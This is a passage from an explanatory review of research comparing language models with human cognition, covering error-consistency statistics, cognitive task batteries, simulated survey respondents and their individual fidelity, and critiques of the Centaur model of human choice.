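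A difference in accuracy also limits κ. If a person is right 75% of the time and a model 95%, κ cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the person also misses every question the model misses. If the model is always right, κ is 0 regardless of which questions the person gets wrong.

Two respondents can use the same strategy and still have a κ of zero, contrary to a claim by Geirhos and colleagues. The version of Model D that never drops a carry has a κ of 0 with each of the five people, though it adds column by column as they do. Two people who add in the same way but slip at random would also average a κ of 0 on sums of equal difficulty. A low κ is good evidence of different processes only when both respondents make plenty of errors and the errors are systematic.

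A recent comparison avoids the problem of the limit because the people and the model were equally accurate. In *MADQA*, a test described in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), respondents search 800 documents to answer questions. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the same search engine, and both got 82.2% right. Their κ was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. People solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed.

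How low 0.24 is depends on how much two people searching the same documents would agree. But the search records also point to a difference in process. People reached about 50% accuracy with their first query, while Gemini reached only about 12% and caught up by searching repeatedly.

### Thirteen tasks and 54 models

Psychologists have often tested language models for effects known from humans one task at a time. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave written versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models from 23 families and compared the error rates in each condition with published human data. Their results therefore show the direction and size of effects, but not whether models and humans agree on individual questions.

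In the *2-back* task, a respondent sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter at the wrong distance. Both people and the models wrongly report a match more often for lures than for ordinary non-matching letters. But the models wrongly report a match for 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people. The excess appeared in 39 of the 54 models and remained when Hou and colleagues left out 16 models that gave nearly the same answer every time.

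The models also barely distinguished lures from real matches. They reported a match only 4.8 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. The lure effect was in the same direction as in people, but most of these models could hardly do the task.

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that may itself name a different colour. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5% for people and from 92.6% to 55.5% for the models, a drop about seven times as large. The models answered with the word instead of the ink colour on 37.6% of the conflicting trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

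People and models can show the same effect even when their scores differ in opposite directions. Both are less accurate at repeating digits backwards than forwards, but the models did much better than people on nine digits forwards (75.0% against 32.7%) and much worse on three digits backwards (61.1% against 96.1%).

People and models sometimes also show effects of similar size. After studying a list of related words, people often claim to recognise a related word that was not on it. People made this error 76.5% of the time and the models 45.1%, but a warning lowered both rates by about five percentage points.

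An average over many models can also look human when few of the models do. In a *go/no-go* task, which requires responding to one colour and holding back for another, people wrongly responded 21.4% of the time and the models 25.4%, and the difference was not reliable. Yet none of the nine largest models, which have at least 27 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), made this mistake.

The confidence results depend on how one measures confidence. In one task, models and people answered two-choice questions and rated how sure they were. The models were right less often than people (65.9% against 72.2%) but gave higher confidence ratings (85.9% against 79.3%). Hou and colleagues also calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means that the ratings carry no information about whether an answer is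 correct. People scored 0.714 and the models 0.573.

When Hou and colleagues used the probability that the models gave to each option instead of the stated rating, the score was 0.763, slightly better than people's. They could do this on enough questions for 41 models. The output probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but the stated ratings did not reflect it well. Depending on which measure was used, the same models could be called worse than people at judging their own answers or about as good.

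Bets are another way to measure confidence. In a task that required a low or high bet on each answer, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Google's Gemma3 27B, bet low every time, although it classified 86.7% of the items correctly. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. The bets mostly reflected a preference for a label, so they are poor evidence about confidence.

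Larger models did better across the tasks, but they were not consistently closer to people. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were more than one human standard deviation from the human average, and this distance did not shrink reliably with size. For the nine largest models, the excess drop on the Stroop task was only 4.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Their excess of false alarms on ordinary 2-back letters was 35.1 points, higher than for the whole group, although the interval is wide with only nine models.

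Results on school tests are similarly mixed. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models were no better at predicting which questions students find hard, and that questions hard for students were often trivial for models. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that process both images and text, larger models matched more able children on mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, while the smallest models matched less able children, who were often younger. Whether larger models make more humanlike errors may depend on which people they are compared with.

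### Whether the written versions are the same tasks

The human data in *CogBattery* come from the original experiments. Nobody gave the written versions to people, so a gap between models and people may come from the change of format. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this. The objection is much stronger for some tasks than others.

It is strongest for tests of memory. In the written 2-back task, the earlier letters stay visible, so a model can look back at letters that people have to remember. This should make the task easier, so memory load is unlikely to explain the extra false alarms. A better explanation is that the model misunderstands the instructions, and Hou and colleagues cite work by Hu and Lewis that traced some 2-back failures to this.

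The Stroop task changes even more when converted to text. People find it hard to name the colour of a word's ink because they read the word automatically. In the text version, a label replaces the ink, so the model receives both the colour and the distracting word as text. If it chooses the wrong one, the error may have little to do with why people find the task hard.

Hou and colleagues required a minimum level of performance to exclude models that could not do the tasks at all. The 2-back excess remained among the 32 models that met it, at 26.6 points. But 19 of the 32 averaged under 60% across matching and non-matching letters, where guessing would give 50%, so the requirement does not rule out that models misunderstood the task.

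The objection is weak for the confidence ratings, because people had answered the same written questions. It does not apply to the false-belief stories, which models got right 77.2% of the time and people 98.3%. These results are the best evidence in the study that models differ from people. The 2-back and Stroop results mainly show that an effect in the same direction in models and people is weak evidence that they are alike. A change of format can also produce an effect in the same direction for a different reason, so the objection does not support reading the lure effect as humanlike.

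Hou and colleagues also tested no closed commercial models, and only three of their 54 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Those three were the only ones that separated matches from lures better than people did, so the averages may not hold for stronger systems.

### Silhouettes and the best commercial models

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of visual grouping, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including commercial ones, and compared their errors with human errors image by image. Fifteen of the models were image-recognition networks, and the other 30 could answer questions about images in words. In one of the four tasks, the models had to identify an object from its black silhouette, choosing among 16 categories. The human answers came from the ten people whose data Geirhos and colleagues had used.

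In the 2020 analysis, networks averaged 54% accuracy on silhouettes, compared with 75% for people. Of the 45 newer models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human ceiling for error consistency (κ = 0.489). The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of that ceiling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency.

Athreya and Malladi argue that the models' higher accuracy does not explain the shortfall, because accuracy does not determine which images a model misses. They are right about that, but Klein and colleagues showed that accuracy limits how high κ can go, and this limit may account for part of the gap. The study also used only 80 images, far below the recommended 1,000, and the count of four rests on estimates with wide intervals. Even among the human pairs, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

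Still, unlike the networks of 2020, some models now combine better-than-human accuracy with roughly human error consistency on this task. The result does not extend to visual grouping in general, because the models' rankings agreed only weakly across the four tasks.

### What shared errors are evidence of

A right answer is weak evidence of which process was used, because every method that works produces it. A person adding by columns, an abacus and a table of stored sums will all give 52 for 38 + 14. Two respondents who both answer 42 have probably both dropped a carry, since few other methods give that answer. Shared errors are therefore stronger evidence of a shared process than shared right answers are, but two other explanations remain.

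The first is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose any method always succeeds on the easy half of a test and succeeds half the time on the hard half. Two respondents who use unrelated methods, and whose errors on the hard half are independent, each score 75%. They agree on all of the easy half and on half of the rest, so observed agreement is 0.75. Expected agreement is 0.625, and κ is 0.33. That is as high as the average for pairs of people on the images of mixed shape and texture.

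Athreya and Malladi show that κ is in effect a measure of shared difficulty. If m is 1 when the model is right about an item and 0 when it is wrong, and p is the share of people who are right about it, then

κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

The covariance Cov(m, p) is positive when the model tends to succeed where more people succeed. Blur in some photographs can make it positive regardless of the process each respondent uses. Comparing errors on items of equal difficulty would remove much of this effect. Comparing the particular wrong answers would also help, because blur is a better explanation for two respondents both failing than for both mistaking a bear for a dog.

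Some studies do find that models and people make similar kinds of errors. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' errors fall into different categories in roughly the same proportions as people's. Studdiford and Lupyan's *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports similar errors on individual everyday reasoning problems.

The second explanation is that models pick up human errors from their training text. People write down their misconceptions, and a model that learns to predict their writing may reproduce the conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Different models also share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude both missed the same 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in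 Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one large set of tests, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer in roughly 60% of the cases where both were wrong, and more often when the models were more accurate.

Shared training text would explain this, though *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also mentions flawed questions as a possible cause. If the answer key is wrong, as it may have been for some sentences in the grammar dispute, an answer counted as a shared error may be correct.

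*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gives an example of an error that models could learn from text. In its test, people and models gave the plurals of invented words, and both sometimes turned "sungus" into "sungi". A person may do this by analogy with "fungi", and a model could pick up the same pattern from spelling alone. People also misread "fomputer" as "computer" and made typing errors, but the models did neither.

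## Matching the variety of human answers

In the adding test, Model B made the same errors as people but gave the same ten answers on every run, while the five people differed from one another. Runs and people vary for different reasons, so sampling a model's answers over many runs may not reproduce the differences between people, although researchers who simulate survey respondents often count each run as one person.

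In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people said yes and a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7, so sampling matched the human total. Suppose the people have settled opinions and the researcher repeats the survey a week later. All 100 people give the same answer as before, but only about 58 of the 100 model runs do, because two independent draws agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The people's answers vary because their opinions differ, while the runs all use the same probabilities and vary by chance.

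### Repeated runs of one model

Some models' answers hardly vary. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) compared 108 people with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the words "even" and "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. People and the model rated the ability of the person described in 60 such sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The model rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale.

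People gave an average rating of 2.07 to the sentences with "even" and 4.31 to those with "only". The model averaged 1.41 and 5.00, so it gave the top rating to every "only" sentence on every run. Both rated the "only" sentences higher, but the estimated gap was 2.20 points for people and 3.58 for the model.

A common way to get more variety is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model more likely to pick unlikely words when it samples. Brousse and Radpour tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the ratings hardly changed. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, sampling rarely produces another. The researchers conclude that repeated runs vary around a single fixed judgment, while people differ in how they interpret a sentence.

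If the model's runs are equivalent to one participant's answers, its larger effect is less surprising. The human mean of 4.31 is taken over people who disagree, and such a mean rarely reaches the end of the scale. A single participant who gave every "only" sentence a 5 would look as extreme as the model.

A model may also have information about the variety of human answers that doesn't appear in its runs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls. When asked in a single call how the answers should be distributed, it correctly put 70% on that answer and 30% on the other. Whether this model has a population match depends on whether the researcher counts its runs or asks it for percentages.

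To separate stable differences between people from noise, researchers can ask everyone twice. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and later chose again. For each word they compared how far apart one person's two colours were (ΔE internal) with how far apart different people's colours were (ΔE population). Averaged over people, the score for a word is

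d = mean of |ΔE internal − ΔE population| / √2

If everyone drew from the same set of associations, a person's answers would differ from each other about as much as from a stranger's, and the score would be near zero. The human average was 15.82. None of the models came close to this, even when Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature or gave each simulated participant a persona with an age, an occupation and a home town. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than the personas did. Models post-trained on human or AI preferences were generally less varied than related models without that training. All the models were small (7 billion parameters), so the result may not hold for current commercial systems.

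### Words that begin with F

A task with hundreds of acceptable answers gives a model more room to vary. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used recordings of 106 people saying as many words beginning with F as they could in one minute. They ran 34 models in 45 configurations, once for each participant, and told the model that person's age, years of education and number of correct words.

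The prompt gave the number of words to produce, so getting close to it should have been easy, but 12 configurations still produced far too many. GPT-4 Turbo's counts differed from the human counts by an average of 57 words. Qiu and colleagues measured variety in the 21 configurations that stayed close to every participant's count.

The people produced 476 different words, 201 of which were each given by only one person. The most varied model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 different words, and the least varied, a version of xAI's Grok, produced 62, although each group gave about 1,790 answers. Newer models were often less varied than older ones. Claude 4 Sonnet produced 74 different words, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110.

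Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured much the same kinds of words as people, but showed less than half the human variety. The correlation between how common a word is in everyday English and how often it was produced was 0.55 for people and 0.54 for the model. Variety also stayed below the human level when each simulated participant was drawn from a randomly chosen model, probably because the models' vocabularies overlap so much.

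The prompts contained little that could distinguish one person's words from another's. Age and education help predict how many words someone will produce, but not so much whether they will think of "fencing" or "ferret". A fuller description of each person might work better, as many researchers who simulate survey respondents assume.

### Item mean, spread and deviation

To simulate a particular respondent, a researcher writes a persona from that person's data and asks the model to answer as that person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three levels at which the predictions can match human answers. They first split each answer into the item mean, the average human answer to the question, and the person's deviation from it. If the item mean is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and Ana answers 80, her deviation is 20.

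Predictions have *item-mean fidelity* if their average for each question equals the human average. They have *distributional fidelity* if their spread around that average also has the same width and shape as the spread of human answers. They have *individual fidelity* if, in addition, each person's predicted deviation from the average matches that person's actual deviation. Distributional fidelity is a population match measured on single questions, and individual fidelity is an *individual match*.

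An invented question with five respondents shows how the levels come apart.

| Person | Answer | Deviation | Same prediction for everyone | Shuffled predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | +20 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 70 | +10 | 60 | 60 |
| Cara | 60 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Dev | 50 | −10 | 60 | 40 |
| Eli | 40 | −20 | 60 | 80 |

The shuffled column contains the five real answers, each moved to another person. Its mean is still 60 and its spread exactly matches the human one, so it has the first two kinds of fidelity. But its correlation with the true deviations is zero, so it contains no information about who gave which answer.

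The usual accuracy scores don't show this. If accuracy is 100 minus the average distance between prediction and answer, predicting 60 for all five people scores 88, which is higher than the 84 for the shuffled predictions.

### Four sets of simulated respondents

Ahn and colleagues applied these distinctions to four public datasets, using the predictions or models the original researchers had released. The Megastudy and Twin-2K-500 drew on the same pool of participants, whose personas covered demographics, personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments, and ANES is a survey of American voters.

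To measure individual fidelity, they subtracted each item's mean human answer from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result, which they call de-meaned R², is 0% for the shuffled predictions in the table and 100% for perfect ones. They also compared each model's accuracy with a baseline that predicts the other participants' average answer.

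| Dataset | Model | Spread relative to people's (median) | De-meaned R² | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 | fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

In three of the four datasets, the predictions varied much less than the human answers. They explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations, and the baseline with no information about the individual was more accurate every time. The models did better on item means. In the Megastudy, the average prediction for a question correlated with the average human answer at 0.77.

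The baseline shows how high a score is possible without any information about the person. Researchers can't use it in place of a model, because it requires other people's answers to the question they want to simulate. A model that scores below the baseline may still be using information about the person. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. This drop shows that GPT-4.1 had used the personas, though they helped its predictions only a little.

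Most of the variance in people's deviations that the model failed to predict was stable, not random. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and their two sets of answers shared 61.2% of the variance in deviations. Since no model could predict the random remainder, the best possible de-meaned R² is about 61%. The model reached 5.3%.

Stable deviations have two parts. If Ana tends to answer 5 points above average on every question, 5 of her 20 points reflect that general tendency, and the other 15, if they persist, are specific to this question. In Twin-2K-500, general tendencies made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, and question-specific deviations made up the other 54.8. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific part, while the model recovered about 10%.

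Richer personas helped only a little. In the Megastudy, de-meaned R² rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4.1 when given the full record.

The personas were most useful when their contents were relevant to the question. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variance. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 points, although people's deviations on those questions were almost as stable. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. A simple regression on the same records reached 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, about three times the model's score, so the records contained some usable information. But the regression was trained on other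 participants' answers to the target questions, which the model did not have.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, which adjusts the model's internal numbers by further training, raised the spread of its predictions in the Megastudy from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Measuring only the spread would therefore show an improvement, but the model's recovery of question-specific deviations fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and its item means moved further from the human ones. The fine-tuned predictions came closer to the shuffled column, with nearly the right amount of variety but less of it assigned to the right people.

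### Two verdicts on GPT-3's survey answers

The ANES predictions come from *Out of One, Many*, the study that made simulated respondents popular. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 thousands of short first-person backstories based on real survey participants and called the result a "silicon sample". They argued that GPT-3 contains many distributions of answers, and that the right backstory selects the one for a particular group.

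The evidence was good at the level of groups. In 2012, 40.4% of the survey's two-party voters reported voting for Mitt Romney, and GPT-3's estimate was 39.1%. Donald Trump's share was 47.7% in the 2016 survey, against an estimate of 43.2%, and 41.2% in the 2020 survey, against an estimate of 47.2%. In another test, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. With GPT-3's predictions, the strength of association between pairs of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human figure by an average of only 0.026.

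Ahn and colleagues reanalysed GPT-3's predictions from that further test for the four questions with ordered answers. The predictions explained 21% of the variance in people's answers for ideology, 19% for party identification, 5% for political interest and 0.05% for patriotism. Their accuracy over all four questions was 75.3, slightly below the item-mean baseline of 76.6. Argyle and colleagues had found a striking correspondence between the same outputs and human data, but Ahn and colleagues found that the outputs distinguished people poorly.

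Both findings can be true, because differences between groups may explain very little of the variation between individuals. Suppose two equally large groups average 55 and 65 on a question, and the standard deviation over everyone is 25. A model that predicts each group's exact average for all its members gets the relation between group and answer right, but explains only 5² / 25² = 4% of the variance in individual answers. Argyle and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the simulated answers in this test to match each person's real answer, and did not evaluate whether the answers matched.

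The reanalysis weakly supports them on one point. Overall, GPT-3's answers were spread almost exactly as widely as people's (0.99), but there were only four questions, and on two of those GPT-3's answers varied less than people's.

In their data on votes, GPT-3 did distinguish between individuals. Its predicted vote agreed with the person's reported vote 85% of the time in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. Always predicting the Democrat would have been right about 60%, 52% and 59% of the time. The backstories included party and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote. For people who leaned towards neither party, agreement fell to between 53% and 62%. GPT-3 can therefore match individuals when the backstory contains nearly all that matters for the answer.

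Newer models have not settled the dispute in favour of silicon samples. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of producing them with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The fast way was at least as good, but samples from both differed meaningfully from the human ones.

### What a retest score rewards

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate specific people. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The first version of the paper reported that simulations built from the interviews reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own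 two weeks later.

Dividing by the retest score is fair to the model because that score serves as the human ceiling, but the resulting percentage has no natural zero. A later version of the paper, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also reports the accuracy of choosing the sample's most common answer for everyone. The scores can then be put on a second scale, where that accuracy is 0% and the retest score is 100%.

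| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest | Distance from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer scores 75% on the retest scale, so a score of 85% or 87% makes the model seem much closer to copying the person than it is. The interview closed about half of the gap between 75% and 100%, which is the part that depends on knowing the individual. Ahn and colleagues found the same problem in Twin-2K-500, where the model reached 89% of retest accuracy and the item-mean baseline reached 93%.

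Half of the distance is still a real gain, and it is better evidence of individual fidelity than anything in the Megastudy. Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interview and survey data agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time.

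Part of the gain comes from finding answers the person had already given. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. This fits the Twin-2K-500 result that personas help most on questions close to their contents. In real-money games where people decided how much to share or whom to trust, the interviews didn't help, and no simulation predicted people's choices better than the average for each game did.

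Fine-tuning had a different effect here than in the Megastudy. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its score rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and the spread of its answers came closer to the human spread. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy had not trained on answers to the questions used to test it. Fine-tuning may mainly teach a model how a person's traits relate to answers on particular questions, and what it learns may not carry over to new questions.

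Good predictions for individuals don't guarantee a realistic population either. With both interview and survey data, the simulated answers had 87% of the human spread. The average correlation between pairs of questions was also too high, at 0.21 compared with 0.12 for people, so someone studying polarisation in this sample would overestimate how ideologically consistent Americans are.

### Which claims need human variety

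A researcher who wants to know the average human answer to a question needs only item-mean fidelity. A model could achieve this by giving the same answer on every run, as long as that answer matched the human average.

Claims about how common an answer is, or how divided a population is, need a population match. So do many claims about experiments, because researchers usually calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers. If the simulated spread is 70% of the human one, the same difference in averages gives an effect size about 1.4 times as large. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, effects were inflated by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic personas and 4.9 with interview and survey data, so narrow spread is probably only part of the cause. Because the number of participants a study needs falls with the square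 of the effect size, a researcher who planned a study from an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about 1/24 of the participants needed.

A model needs individual fidelity to fill in a particular person's missing answer or predict how that person would respond to something new. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 papers that applied simulated respondents and presented them favourably. They found that only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported an item-mean baseline. The 52 papers are not a representative sample of the field, but they include some of its most cited work.

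A model of how one person arrives at an answer does not have to reproduce the variety of answers across a population. For example, a model of how someone searches a remembered list could be correct even if it gave the same answers every time. Brousse and Radpour take the lack of variety in Llama's ratings as a reason to doubt that language models are suitable models of human cognition. This is a good objection to using 20 runs in place of 20 people, but a weaker objection to treating the model as a single reader of the sentences.

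Even then, the researcher has to check that the human average represents actual participants. If half the participants answer 20 and the other half answer 100, the item mean is 60, and a model that answers 60 matches the average but none of the people. The split was milder in the grammar test, where one group of participants rejected "themselves" for a single person and another accepted it. A model that gave such sentences an intermediate rating would match the average of the two groups but have neither group's grammar.

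## Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

Some of the survey simulations used models trained on people's earlier answers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to psychological experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicts which option a person will choose next, and they present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

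### How Centaur learned

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, and compiled a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, most of them on learning and decision-making. They wrote out each participant's whole session as text, starting with the instructions and then giving each question, the person's choice and any feedback. They could use only experiments that still make sense as text.

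In one of these experiments, the *two-step task*, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose someone finds treasure after their ship goes to the other ship's usual planet. A person who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while a person who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. People mix these two strategies in varying proportions.

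Binz and colleagues trained the model only to predict the words that recorded a person's choice, so the training rewarded only agreement with people. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. This took about five days on a single processor.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

For the first test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. They scored each model by its *negative log-likelihood*, the average surprisal of the choices people made, in natural logarithms. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's actual choice, and Llama scored 0.58 (56%).

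They also compared Centaur with 14 established models, most of them sets of equations that psychologists wrote for one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. The established models scored 0.56 (57%) on average, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Three further tests used material that differed from the training data.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
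| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Psych-101 includes games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It also contains no experiments on logical reasoning, and Binz and colleagues had no cognitive model of logical reasoning to compare with Centaur.

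The comparison with cognitive models gives Centaur one advantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person separately. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameter values to everyone, while Centaur could read all of a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one.

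Centaur's accuracy depends heavily on having a person's earlier choices as input. In two experiments whose questions were independent of one another, it beat the estimated best possible score because it picked up patterns across each person's successive answers. When it had to predict each answer without the others as input, it only matched the specialised models.

Even so, there is a reasonable case for calling Centaur a model of cognition. The theory that best describes how people choose between gambles does not explain how they learn or plan, whereas Centaur predicts choices in all of these areas and in some tasks it never trained on. It also shares at least one human weakness, which is difficulty predicting an artificial agent. In a game where participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent, Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the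 agent, and the human participants had shown the same pattern. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

### Running Centaur without a human record

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave nothing like a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 55 rounds, notices it has stopped paying, and plays another for 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays the game itself, it never switches machines.

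Binz and colleagues therefore also fed Centaur's own choices back into it. On the *horizon task*, a game with two slot machines, its average reward was 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. On the two-step task, some runs looked like planning, some like repeating choices that had been rewarded, and some like a mixture of the two. This variation resembled the variation across people, which is evidence of a population match.

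Namazova and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own choices and reached a less favourable conclusion. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, although the task was in its training data. It could still earn a similar average reward to people, since two players can earn the same amount in different ways, but the result is harder to reconcile with humanlike exploration. Settling the conflict would require running both analyses on the same simulated games.

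In a second task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur switched machines less reliably than plain Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data came from a simple learning program, so the test does not measure exactly how far the models' behavior is from people's, but people normally switch within a few rounds.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using the old rule, or stopped using the correct one, far more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and producing humanlike ones.

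### Changed instructions

Centaur's input includes the instructions for each experiment, so researchers can check whether its predictions depend on them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had fitted people's choices best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. They reasoned that a model that understood its task would fall to chance in the first two conditions and always answer J in the third.

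Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions, and also when it was told to output J. When it was given only the past choices, it beat them on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted human choices. Its predictions got significantly worse with every change to the input, so the instructions and descriptions had some influence. Some accounts make the result sound more extreme. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* reported that Centaur went on choosing the "correct answers" after being told to choose option A.

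The order to output J is also a doubtful test of understanding, because the rest of the input was the record of a real participant who had never received that order and had often chosen something else. Anyone predicting this participant's next choice would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. A fairer test would give Centaur the order without the record and let it make every choice itself, since a person who had agreed to press J would do so from the first round.

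The experiment shows that Centaur can beat the cognitive models on some tasks using little more than a person's past choices, so its lead over them is weak evidence that it represents the tasks as people do.

### Human limits

*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and so shows "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. The paper's examples include superhuman recall of digits and implausible reaction times.

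A language model would behave like this for two reasons. It has the whole string of digits in its input, as in the written memory tasks of *CogBattery*, while people have to remember it. If the model has to state a reaction time, it prints a number that need not be related to how long its computation took.

Whether this counts against Centaur depends on how detailed a process match is being claimed. A model without human memory limits could still weigh risks as people do. But memory limits also affect choices. When people have to keep other things in mind during the two-step task, they plan less and rely more on repeating choices that were rewarded. A model of how people do this task needs either the memory limit or some substitute for it.

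### Response times and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with human measurements it had not been trained on, including response times. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when the outcome is more uncertain, as measured by *entropy*. For two options, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%. Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of predictions from Centaur, Llama and the cognitive models for nearly four million responses. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'.

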